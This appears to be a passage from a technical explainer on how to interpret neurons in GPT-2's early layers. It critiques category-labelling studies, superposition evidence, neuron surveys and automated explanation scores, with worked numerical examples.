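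Next, one has to choose the number of groups. A common aid is the silhouette score. For each token, let *a* be its average distance to the other tokens in its group and *b* its average distance to the tokens in the nearest other group. The token's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the whole division is the average over tokens. Suppose a list has three equal groups, with a cosine of 0.60 within groups and 0.27 between them, and take 1 minus the cosine as the distance. Dividing the list into its three groups gives a score of (0.73 − 0.40)/0.73, or 0.45. Merging two of the groups lowers the score to 0.30, and so does splitting one of them at random. The score has no value for a single group, however, so it can't show that a list should not be divided at all.

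Pichat and colleagues fixed the number of groups at five, so the number of groups doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. For neuron 3721 in layer 0, GPT-4o's five groups in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* are "legal terms", "accusations", "claims & charges", "legal actions" and "legal roles", which are all parts of one subject that the paper calls "legal concepts".

Clustering algorithms also find groups in random lists. Two random tokens in GPT-2 small have an average cosine of 0.27, but in a random list of 100 tokens, a token's closest match will have a cosine of about 0.41 with it if the cosines are roughly normally distributed. The algorithm groups such pairs, so similarity within groups will exceed similarity between groups even if the tokens have nothing in common. Matched random lists therefore provide the baseline for the silhouette score, as they do for average similarity.

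Resampling shows whether the groups depend on a few tokens. One draws 80 of the 100 tokens at random, clusters them, and repeats this a few hundred times. One then calculates how often each pair of tokens shares a group, counting only the draws that contain both. If *whiskey* and *alcohol* are together 95% of the time but *whiskey* and *cocoa* only half of the time, the boundary between alcohol and sweet food is unreliable. Stable groups can still be uninteresting, such as a group of word fragments that might come back in every draw.

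### The idea that layer-0 neurons supply the groups

Pichat and colleagues suggest that a layer-1 neuron builds its category from parts of the categories of the layer-0 neurons most strongly connected to it, which they call its precursors. In neuron 113, one precursor might contribute drinks and another countries. Two 2025 papers by Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* and *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, develop this idea by comparing the top 100 tokens of each of the 6,400 layer-1 neurons with those of its ten strongest precursors. The papers' terms come from psychology, and "attention" doesn't refer to the model's attention heads.

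| Term | Meaning | What the papers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priming | Tokens that activate the precursors strongly also activate the layer-1 neuron strongly | Rank correlation between a token's place on the neuron's list and its summed activation in the precursors | 0.94 |
| Attention | Precursors with larger connection weights have more influence | Rank correlation between a token's place on the list and the summed weights of the precursors that share it | 0.999 |
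| Phasing | Tokens shared with several precursors have higher activations | Rank correlation between a token's activation and the number of precursors that share it | 0.976 on average |
| Clipping | The neuron takes over only some of a precursor's top tokens, and these resemble one another | Mean cosine of the shared tokens, compared with all the precursor's top tokens | 0.537 and 0.399 |

A "taken-cluster" is the set of tokens that appear on both lists. In the paper's example of clipping, neuron 3537 in layer 0 shares *reimburse*, *insured*, *deductible* and *coverage* with neuron 10 in layer 1, so the taken-cluster is about health insurance. Clusters from different precursors can add to one another, as when one precursor contributes *manager* and another contributes the football managers *Wenger*, *Klopp* and *Mourinho*. They can also overlap. If one precursor responded to weapons and another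 to kitchen utensils, phasing would favour *knife* and *cleaver*, which belong to both categories.

These very high correlations seem to be between averages. For priming, Pichat and colleagues appear to have averaged over all 6,400 layer-1 neurons at each of the 100 places on the list before correlating, which reduces random variation by a factor of 80. If that variation is independent from neuron to neuron, a correlation of about 0.03 within each neuron would be enough to produce 0.94. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for the connection weights, a much stronger relationship. The paper's graphs for single neurons also show weaker trends than the averages.

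For phasing, the paper reports a separate correlation for each neuron, but 0.976 is too high for a correlation across individual tokens, because many of them must have the same number of precursors. If 60% of a neuron's top tokens are shared with no precursor, 30% with one and 10% with two, the rank correlation can't exceed 0.87, even if activation always rises with the number of precursors. The researchers probably averaged tokens with equal numbers of precursors before computing the correlation. The direction of the effect is convincing, since it is positive in 99% of neurons, but its size is therefore unknown.

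The paper also combines the three factors in a regression. Taken separately, they explain 74%, 75% and 54% of the variance in a token's place on the list. These shares add up to more than 200%, so the factors must overlap heavily. This overlap is expected because the summed weight and the summed activation both rise with the number of precursors that share the token. Pichat and colleagues also suspect an overlap and call the regression illustrative only.

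### Are the shared tokens a meaningful part of the precursor's list?

In 86% of the 64,000 pairs of a layer-1 neuron and a precursor, the two lists share fewer than six tokens. Pichat and colleagues tested this figure against an assumed 5% and concluded that layer-1 neurons are very selective. But two lists of 100 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would share only 0.2 tokens on average, and fewer than one pair in ten million would share six or more. Real lists favour certain tokens, such as rare fragments, which makes overlaps more likely, but hardly by enough to explain the 9,007 pairs that share at least six. The overlap is remarkably large, and strongly connected neurons clearly tend to respond to the same tokens.

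In those 9,007 pairs, the shared tokens have a mean cosine similarity of 0.537, against 0.394 for the precursor's other tokens. The shared tokens are more similar than the precursor's whole list in 95% of cases, and significantly so in 81%. The result is weaker with embeddings from BERT, another language model, where the difference is 0.015 and has the expected sign in 68% of cases.

Variants of the same word tend to appear on both lists or on neither, which is one reason for caution. Suppose the six shared tokens are three words with two variants each. If the two variants of each word have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.4, the average over all pairs is already 0.50.

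Tokens on two lists at once should also resemble each other more than tokens on one, whatever the lists contain, because tokens that rank high for two neurons share a component along each neuron's input weights. If random tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.26, the rough estimate for GPT-2 XL, being on a precursor's list adds 0.14. Adding the same amount for the second list gives 0.54, almost exactly what the paper found. The two neurons' weights are probably related, in which case the second list would add less, so this may not explain the whole difference. The comparison still needs a baseline, such as the tokens that a precursor shares with an artificial neuron whose weights are as similar to the precursor's as the other neuron's are.

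The paper also maps each precursor's tokens onto a plane and finds that the average position of the shared tokens is in a different quadrant from that of the rest in 87% of 1,610 pairs. This adds little to the evidence, because randomly chosen quadrants would differ in 75% of pairs. The two groups also make up the whole list, so if one group's average is to the left of the list's average, the other's must be to the right.

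*Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* compares taken-clusters from different precursors of the same neuron. In 9,463 comparisons, the mean cosine between clusters was 0.453, higher than the 0.399 within a precursor's entire list. If one precursor supplied drinks and another countries, the two clusters should instead be about as dissimilar as random tokens. The clusters that neuron 121 in layer 1 shares with three precursors, for example, are all about claims and allegations, and all three contain *claim* and *allegedly*. Phasing therefore seems to make a list more uniform, which is the opposite of what would explain neuron 113. The average may hide neurons whose precursors contribute unrelated groups, such as neuron 1, whose Latin American names, football terms and words for employment come from three different layer-0 neurons, according to Pichat and colleagues.

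Two more of that paper's tests would succeed with almost any groups. The first compares GPT-4o's groups for a layer-1 neuron with the groups for its precursors. In 99.8% of cases, tokens in the precursors' groups were more similar to each other than to tokens in the layer-1 neuron's groups, but this is nearly always true of any two groups. In the second test, each pair of groups shared an average of only 0.35 tokens, which Pichat and colleagues consider low, but two random sets of 20 tokens would share 0.008.

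### What a connection weight leaves out

Pichat and colleagues write a neuron's input as Σ w x + b, where each *x* is the activation of a precursor neuron and *w* is the weight of its connection. This formula describes a network whose neurons connect directly to one another, which the neurons in GPT-2 XL do not. A layer-1 neuron has 1,600 input weights, one for each number in the residual stream, while layer 0 has 6,400 neurons. None of the weights stored in the model is therefore the weight of a connection between two neurons.

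Footnotes in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* and *The Process of Categorical Clipping* settle which weights the researchers used. They took them from OpenAI's dataset, which defines the connection between a layer-0 neuron and a layer-1 neuron as

C = Σ_k w_out,k · g_k · w_in,k.

Here *k* runs over the 1,600 dimensions of the residual stream, w_out contains the layer-0 neuron's output weights, w_in contains the layer-1 neuron's input weights, and g contains the learned scale factors of the normalisation before the layer-1 MLP. For example, if there were only three dimensions, output weights (1, 0, 2), scale factors (1, 2, 0.5) and input weights (0.5, 1, 1) would give C = 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The connection is large if the layer-0 neuron's output weights, once scaled, point in a similar direction to the layer-1 neuron's input weights.

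This is a sensible definition, but it covers only one of the routes into the layer-1 neuron. Apart from a correction for centring, the neuron's full input is

(Σ_j a_j C_j + **w**′ · **r**) / s + b′.

The sum runs over all 6,400 layer-0 neurons, and a_j is the activation of neuron j. The vector **r** is everything else in the residual stream at that position, namely the token embedding, the position vector, the output of the attention heads in layers 0 and 1, and the bias of the layer-0 MLP. *s*, **w**′ and b′ mean the same as in the formula for layer 0.

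The token embedding is the most worrying omission. A layer-1 neuron reads the embedding directly, so it could respond to *whiskey* without any input from layer 0. If a layer-0 neuron's output weights point in a similar direction to its input weights, it amplifies what it reads. A layer-1 neuron strongly connected to it then has similar input weights too, and both neurons respond to the same tokens because they read the same embedding. This could produce all the correlations in the table, even if the layer-0 neuron contributed very little to the layer-1 neuron's input.

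Attention creates an indirect route that C doesn't measure. When a layer-0 neuron is active on an earlier word, it changes the residual stream there, and an attention head in layer 1 can copy part of that change to the current position. The studies can't detect this route because they use only average activations per token.

The choice of ten precursors is also narrow. If a neuron's 6,400 connection weights were normally distributed around zero, the ten largest would account for only about 1.7% of the sum of their squares. Real weights may be more concentrated, but these papers don't show how much of a neuron's input its top ten precursors supply. The top ten also exclude negative connections, which might keep a group of tokens off the token list. A precursor with a large weight also contributes nothing on tokens where it is inactive, because its contribution is its activation times the weight.

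One could easily run the model on texts that contain *whiskey*, *vanilla* and *Denmark*, compute every term of neuron 113's input, and see whether the layer-0 neurons contribute more than the embedding. One could then set the strongest contributors to their average activation and check whether neuron 113 responds less.

### The idea that unrelated features share a neuron

Superposition explains mixed neurons as a result of having too few neurons. Layer 1 has 6,400 neurons, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each with properties that may be worth representing. A model can represent more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. For example, ten neurons can represent 45 features if each feature activates a different pair. Each neuron then responds to nine features, so its top tokens look like a mixture, but the active pair still identifies the feature. Pichat and colleagues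 cite Anthropic's claim that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features.

The arrangement fails when several features are active at once. If neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all active, the features could be those assigned to pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those assigned to 1–3 and 2–4. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Features in the first layers often meet this condition, because each position has only one current token, and no token is both a drink and a country. Drinks and countries can share neuron 113 with little ambiguity, as long as other neurons help to tell them apart.

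On this view, the groups on a list need not be related. They may appear together only because the model had to represent each of them somewhere.

### Telling the explanations apart

The two ideas are partly compatible, since one concerns where a neuron's groups come from and the other concerns why the model would put unrelated groups on one neuron. Pichat and colleagues use both in their October 2024 paper, where they describe a neuron's category as a superposition of parts that its precursors supply. The ideas still lead to different expectations about neuron 113.

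| Test | If precursors supply the groups | If unrelated features share the neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence the layer-0 neurons that respond to countries | Neuron 113 responds less to countries but as before to drinks | No firm prediction, since the features could come from the embedding |
| Compare groups on one list with groups from different neurons' lists | Groups on one list are often related, because of phasing | Groups on one list are no more related than groups from different lists |
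| Use many layer-1 neurons to tell drinks from countries | No firm prediction | Much more accurate than using neuron 113 alone |

The comparison of groups again needs artificial neurons with random weights as a baseline.

A third possibility is that drinks and countries are one category for the model. In that case, later layers should use the neuron's activation in the same way for both. Under superposition, they should combine it with the activations of different neurons depending on whether the token is a drink or a country.

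Mixed lists occur in layer 0, where neurons have no precursors, so something other than precursors must be able to produce them. For example, the list for neuron 1 in layer 0 contains *Sega*, *Bungie* and *Gamer*; *appellant*, *parole* and *affidavit*; *apparel* and *robe*; and *Beach* and *attractions*. If precursors were the main cause, layer 0 should have few mixed lists, but the average similarity of top tokens is slightly lower there than in layer 1. Precursors may still shape the mixtures in layer 1.

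Neuron 113 doesn't fit arbitrary sharing perfectly either. Alcohol, tobacco and sweet food are all things people consume for pleasure, and three groups chosen at random would seldom be so closely related. Only the countries have no obvious link to the other groups. The neuron may represent two features, one of them fairly broad, but this is only a guess because it rests on a single neuron that Pichat and colleagues picked as an example.

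### Splitting the weights instead of the list

One can also look for the parts of a mixture in the neuron's weights, without starting from its top tokens. ROTATE, a 2026 method tested on newer models than GPT-2, splits a neuron's weights into "vocabulary channels". For neuron 113, such a split might express the input weights as the sum of one vector that picks out drinks and sweets and another that picks out countries.

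Such a result would need a control, because one can write any vector **w** as a sum of two others in infinitely many ways:

**w** = ½(**w** + **v**) + ½(**w** − **v**) for any **v**.

Searching all these possibilities for parts that relate to readable sets of tokens will probably find some in random weights too. Running the same search on artificial neurons with random weights would show how readable the parts have to be to be evidence of something the model learned.

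## The kinds of neuron that surveys of the early layers report

A few printed lists, such as neuron 113's, can't show what most early neurons are like, so several research groups have classified neurons in bulk. The most detailed survey of GPT-2 is *Universal Neurons*, in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that reappear in separately trained copies of the same model. They expected these neurons to be the easiest to interpret, since an accidental mixture of tokens is unlikely to arise twice.

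### Matching neurons across copies of GPT-2

A model's weights start as random numbers. Two copies with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights end up with different neurons, so neuron 16 in one copy has no particular connection to neuron 16 in the other. Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. Other researchers trained all ten as replications of OpenAI's original models.

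They ran the copies on 100 million tokens of varied text and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four, so a neuron's counterpart could be in any layer. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept only the running totals needed to calculate the correlations.

The best match among 98,304 candidates may have a fairly high correlation even if no candidate is a true counterpart. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and again took the best match. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the four other copies, of

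r_neuron − r_mixture,

where r_neuron is its highest correlation with any neuron in that copy and r_mixture its highest correlation with any mixture. They called a neuron universal if this average exceeds 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold follows from theory.

By this standard, 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, or about 1.3%. The share is 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in EleutherAI's Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but size alone can't explain the difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of neurons. Their study didn't include GPT-2 XL.

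A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had one in every copy, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth. Universal neurons are inactive on most text and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to other neurons are usually roughly normally distributed.

### Testing hundreds of labels automatically

After reading through many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every position in the text a yes or a no, such as whether the token contains a digit or whether grammar-tagging software classes it as a plural. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the label explains:

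1 − [(1 − β) σ₀² + β σ₁²] / σ².

Here β is the share of positions labelled yes, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the activation within the yes and no positions, and σ² is its overall variance.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one word, which makes up 1% of the text, and 0 everywhere else. The label "is this word" scores 1. If the label "begins with the same letter" covers 4% of the text, including the word, it scores only 0.24, because the neuron is inactive at most of those positions. A label that covers only half of the word's occurrences scores 0.50. A label scores high only if the neuron responds to nearly everything the label covers and to little else.

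But a neuron can pass only if someone thought of the right label. Labels for capital letters and plurals are easy to generate, while a label for drinks would need a list of drinks. Gurnee and colleagues say that their tests leave many interpretable neurons unclassified, particularly those that respond to meaning. We therefore can't tell from the survey how rare semantic categories are in the early layers.

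| Type | What activates the neuron | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly layers 0 and 1 |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Position | Certain positions in the text, whatever the token | Mostly layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
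| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic, a region or a kind of text | No overall pattern reported |

Neuron 16 in GPT-2 XL, with its verbs and verb beginnings, would fit the syntax type, which isn't specific to early layers.

### Neurons for one word

Unigram neurons, the most common type, often have near duplicates in the same model, but these duplicates can differ in detail. Gurnee and colleagues distinguished a token such as *an* used as a whole word from the same token at the start of a longer word (*anagram*) or in the middle of one (*gigantism*). Some neurons that respond to the same token differ in how they respond to these uses.

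It is not obvious why a model would need several neurons for one word when a single neuron with larger output weights could do the same job. One suggestion is that training penalises large weights, which favours splitting the output across several neurons. Replacing one neuron with two identical ones, each with half the output weights, halves the penalty on the output weights but doubles the penalty on the input weights. The total penalty therefore falls only if the squared length of the output weights is more than twice that of the input weights. Gurnee and colleagues also found few neurons with nearly identical weights, which they think favours two other explanations: the duplicates may make independent errors that average out, or they may respond to the same common word but to different rare ones. If the second explanation is right, some unigram neurons are mixed, but ordinary text seldom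 shows this because the other words are rare.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) had already reported word neurons in another family of models, Meta's OPT, whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive. It calls a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it is active at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens occurs. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons.

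A detector responds mostly to variants of a single word, such as *title*, *titles* and *Title*, or *school*, *schools* and *schooling*. Some respond to a slightly broader group, such as a neuron for *he*, *him* and *himself*. In the largest model, detectors cover at most about 1,500 tokens in any one layer but more than 10,000 across all layers, because each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers don't.

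Voita and colleagues also compared the detectors' output weights with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. For more than 80% of detectors, the output weights point away from the vectors of the tokens that activate them. The neuron for *weather* promotes *patterns* and *conditions*, which are plausible next words, and suppresses *weather* itself. The model appears to use the neuron partly to remove the current word from the residual stream, which a list of the neuron's top tokens would not show.

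### Letters, positions and topics

For 18 of the 26 letters, there is an alphabet neuron with an excess correlation above 0.5. Neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, whose list includes *Memphis*, *Mick*, *Monroe* and *Munich*, may be one of them. If so, the single letter *M* should activate it more strongly than any of these names.

Position neurons are a more serious problem for token lists. Voita and colleagues identified them in OPT by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron is active. If f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position *p*, f is the average of these shares and *T* is the number of positions, then the mutual information is

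I = (1/T) Σ_p [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))].

If a neuron is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second, the mutual information between its activity and token position is 0.69 nats. If it is active 40% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, the mutual information is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05 that Voita and colleagues used. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, they found ten neurons that respond to different, regularly spaced ranges of positions and together cover the whole text.

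*Universal Neurons* used the same procedure on GPT-2 and confirmed that it has such neurons too. This is somewhat surprising, since GPT-2 already adds a position vector to every token embedding and could have learned the same information in those vectors.

Suppose a neuron is active only at the first three positions of OpenAI's 64-token excerpts. Of 10,000 tokens that each occur twice, about 22 will by chance fall in those positions both times. Those tokens would have the highest possible average activation but nothing in common. If each token were run through the model alone, the neuron would be active on the entire vocabulary, because every token would be in first position.

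The survey's semantic neurons come closest to what people usually mean by a category. Gurnee and colleagues show three that respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. They searched for semantic neurons using the source of each text (medical abstracts, for example) and topics they had labelled by hand. Both describe whole passages, so they are better suited to finding a neuron for medical writing than one for the names of medicines.

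These types leave out a large group of early neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that activate very often have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, with cosines down to about −0.8. When such a neuron is active, it subtracts part of what it reads from the residual stream. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network and few are universal, but the survey doesn't explain their function.

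### Neurons for many unrelated word sequences

A year before *Universal Neurons*, some of the same researchers reported a less tidy picture of the early layers in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). They used sparse probing to search seven Pythia models for more than 100 properties of text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. A sparse probe may use only *k* neurons, so with *k* = 1 it finds the single neuron that best predicts the property.

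The procedure first shortlists neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, then selects the best *k* and fits a logistic regression to them. The researchers scored the result on new texts with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where *P* is precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are correct) and *R* is recall (how many true cases it finds).

For the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as *social security* and *prime factors*. The texts for *social security* ended in that phrase, in *social* followed by a different word, or in a different word followed by *security*, so a neuron that responds to just one of the two words would do badly at picking out the full phrase. For every compound word, they found many single neurons that separated the texts ending in it from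 the others almost perfectly.

They then tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text and found that the neurons also respond to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to *prime factors*, but in 16 of its 20 strongest examples from 10 billion tokens, it responds to part of a German word beginning with *Schönhe*. Someone who read only those 20 examples would have no reason to suspect a connection with mathematics.

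A neuron can do well in the first test and badly in the second because the compound word is common in the first and rare in the second. Suppose a neuron responds to every *social security* and to 0.1% of everything else. If the phrase ends 20% of the test texts, 99.6% of the neuron's responses there are correct. If the phrase occurs at one position in 100,000 in ordinary text, only about 1% of its responses there are correct. The researchers met the same problem with a neuron that appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95, but more than half of its activations were on section headings.

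The model may still be able to tell the sequences apart by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three neurons that respond to *social security*. Each neuron also responds to many other things, but the sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed, as superposition predicts. Single neurons predicted compound words better than random mixtures of neurons did, so the information isn't spread arbitrarily over the whole layer.

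### What the weights can show

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. A neuron that detects *social security* must stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. In a simplified version, each word adds *w* to the neuron's input and the bias is −1.5*w*, so the input is 0.5*w* with both words and −0.5*w* with one. If *w* is 1, GELU turns these inputs into 0.35 and −0.15, and if *w* is 10, into 5 and almost exactly 0. Large input weights with a large negative bias therefore separate the full phrase from a single word more sharply, which limits interference when a neuron handles many sequences. In all seven models, this combination was most pronounced in the early layers, and they concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use superposition much more than the rest.

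However, *Universal Neurons* reports the same combination in the neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2, and treats the resulting rare, strong activations as a sign that a neuron responds to only one thing. Any neuron that is inactive on most text and strongly active on a little of it will tend to have such weights, whether it responds to one word or to fifty unrelated phrases. The weights are good evidence that a neuron is selective, but they can't show how many things it responds to.

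Two other results from the Pythia study don't apply directly to GPT-2. Pythia's layer-0 MLP runs in parallel with attention, so it receives only the current token, and neurons for word sequences can't appear before layer 1. In GPT-2 they could appear in layer 0. The study also found neurons for the language or type of text mainly in the middle layers, but Gibson's later work showed that the first layer of GPT-2 small also has neurons sensitive to such context.

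### Topics on the output side

Lim and Lauw also found mixtures in GPT-2, but in the tokens that a neuron promotes or suppresses as predictions. They read MLP neurons' output weights directly as effects on the vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron had on average 9.1 topics among its promoted tokens and 3.8 among its suppressed ones. The suppressed tokens supplied only about half as many words to search, so one would expect fewer topics there anyway.

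The example from GPT-2 small, neuron 245 in layer 11, has six topics. The best two, about markets and about colours and shapes, have coherence scores of 0.197 and 0.187. Only these two are convincing, because the other four score between 0.069 and 0.106, while the best topic in a random pool of words averages 0.145. The results are also weak evidence about the first layers, because the averages cover all layers. For a neuron in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, the direct reading skips the 47 layers that would process its output before the model makes a prediction.

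### How the surveys fit together

A neuron that responds mainly to one word can have a list of top tokens that looks like a category. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on *whiskey* in its various spellings and at most 0.3 on anything else. The rest of its top 100 tokens activate it only weakly, but in layer 0 they may well be tokens with similar embeddings, such as *bourbon* and *vodka*. The list would beat a random baseline and suggest the label "drinks", although the neuron mainly separates one word from all others. The sharp drop in activation after the first few tokens would reveal this.

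If no other token gives the neuron a positive input, the rest of the list is even more misleading. GELU's output is closer to zero for strongly negative inputs than for moderately negative ones, so tokens that fit the neuron's weights very badly would rank above those that nearly fit.

Most of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose token groups Pichat and colleagues compared don't seem to be word neurons. In layer 0, the gap between the lowest and highest groups implies that the activations on a list have a standard deviation of only about 0.3. The 100 tokens on a typical list therefore activate the neuron about equally strongly, with no drop after the first few. This is a rough inference from averages over a selected third of the layer, but it suggests that word neurons, the most common type of universal neuron, are uncommon among neurons in general.

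Selecting universal neurons also favours those that are easy to describe. Suppose a neuron responds equally to drinks and countries, and its closest match in another copy of the model responds equally to drinks and verbs. If all three groups are equally rare in the text, the two neurons have a correlation of about 0.5, and subtracting the baseline brings the excess correlation below the threshold. Neither neuron counts as universal, even if every copy of the model has neurons that respond to drinks, countries and verbs. A neuron for a single word has a much better chance of passing, because all copies use the same vocabulary. The neurons that are not universal may therefore still respond to something meaningful, and most early neurons may lack the clear labels that universal ones have.

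The Pythia study instead selected neurons by starting from particular phrases, and found neurons that respond to many phrases. The two results are compatible, since a layer can contain a few neurons that respond to single words and many that respond to a mix of phrases. But neither study classified a random sample of neurons from the first two layers, so the proportion of each kind remains unknown.

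## Testing a category label on new text and by intervention

Lee and colleagues show five machine-written labels for neuron 546 in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, including "words related to retail and stores" and "words related to retail and products". Both fit *retailers*, *shops* and *store*, but only the second clearly covers *furniture* or *detergent*. Choosing between them requires testing which better predicts the neuron's activation on text that wasn't used to write the labels.

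### Predicting activations from a label

OpenAI automated this kind of test in 2023 for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the labels and then acted as a simulator. Given only a neuron's label and some new excerpts, it predicted the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction could be an average weighted by probability, so if GPT-4 gave 0 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the predicted activation was 2.

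The explanation score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*,

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²],

over all the tokens in ten excerpts. Five of these contain very high activations and five are random. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so GPT-4 didn't need to know how large the neuron's activations are.

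The average score was about 0.15, so a typical label accounts for around 2% of the variance in activation. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, meaning the label accounts for at least 64% of the variance, but said most of these neurons are not very interesting. Huang and colleagues reported about 1,700 neurons with scores that high.

Scores are higher in the early layers. According to Lee and colleagues, most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are in the first few layers, with a peak in layer 1. But even if all 1,700 neurons above 0.8 were in layers 0 and 1, they would make up only 13% of the neurons there. So GPT-4 did not find a label that predicts activations well for most early neurons.

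A label can look right to someone who already sees a neuron's activations and still be too vague to predict them. Lee and colleagues chose neurons that OpenAI's method had explained comparatively well, then rated labels themselves while looking at the activations. They gave labels written by GPT-4 with OpenAI's prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. In a simulation test on neurons chosen in the same way, such labels scored only 0.23, though the simulator was GPT-3.5, which may have made worse predictions than GPT-4 would have.

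### Comparing the label with a lookup table

OpenAI also predicted activations without a label, from a table of each token's average activation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe this baseline in *Automated Interpretability*, along with a variant in which GPT-4 wrote its label from the top tokens in the table.

The table is especially useful for early neurons because it gives the highest score that any label referring only to the current token could reach on the same text. A token's mean activation is the best prediction one can make from the token alone. If the averages are accurate, the table's correlation with the real activations is the square root of the share of variance that depends on the current token, so a share of 29% gives a correlation of 0.54.

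If the table scores much higher than the label, the label leaves out something about which tokens activate the neuron. For example, if the table scores 0.90 and the label "retail and stores" scores 0.30, the neuron probably responds to other tokens too, or much more strongly to some retail words than to others. If the label scores higher than the table, it must capture something about the context. OpenAI compared neurons with this kind of baseline and found some that respond to similes.

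The averages have to come from different text than the test uses. If a token occurs only once and the table includes that occurrence, the token's average is the same activation the table is supposed to predict.

### Scores that need no label

Because OpenAI's test mixes high-activation excerpts with others, it is possible to score well without knowing what the neuron responds to. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a simple rule on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. The rule predicts 1 for every token in the five high-activation excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. Its average score was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

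To see why this works, suppose a neuron has the same activation on eight of the 64 tokens in each of the five high-activation excerpts and is inactive everywhere else. The rule is wrong about most tokens in those excerpts, but it still has a correlation of 0.26 with the activations because all the activity is in the half of the tokens that the rule selects.

Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts that makes the rule possible. But a simulator can gain in a similar way by guessing the general level of activation in each excerpt correctly. To find out how much it gains, Chen splits the score into two parts:

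r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. With Chen's average figures for GPT-4, the first part comes to about 0.13. So most of GPT-4's low score comes from distinguishing tokens within an excerpt, which is what a test of a token category should measure.

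A simpler check is to shuffle the labels so that each neuron gets another neuron's label. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev's average score was 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones. OpenAI's labels therefore contain information about their neurons, even though most of the labels predict activation poorly.

Cutting excerpts around the highest activation causes a related problem, because the position of the marked tokens can reveal the answer. In tests stored on Neuronpedia, a language model is given a short text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label of a feature that a second network learned from GPT-2 small. Chen found that the activation peak is exactly in the middle of 91% of the excerpts in which the feature is active. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, compared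 with only 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, but a rule that only counts the marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, did almost as well. Cutting the excerpts at random distances from the peak removes the clue that its position gives.

### When two labels disagree

Neuronpedia has two labels for neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described its tokens as "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described them as mentions of a specific basketball player, including game statistics, and sequences of repeated numerals or similar patterns. Both models used OpenAI's method, as adapted by Neuronpedia. Neither label has a score, and the page shows no activations to compare the labels with.

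The labels are partly compatible, since a basketball player has a personal name. Perhaps several of the excerpts GPT-5 saw happened to be about the same player. But the labels lead to different predictions about other tokens. *Paris* should activate the neuron only if the first label is right, and a row of identical digits should activate it only if the second label is right. If both activate it, each label describes part of what the neuron responds to. If neither does, both labels may be based on coincidences in a few excerpts.

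Labels also differ because English has many ways to say roughly the same thing. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels. One label refers to pizza "and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. In May 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a version of its labelling method that asks the model to leave out phrases like this.

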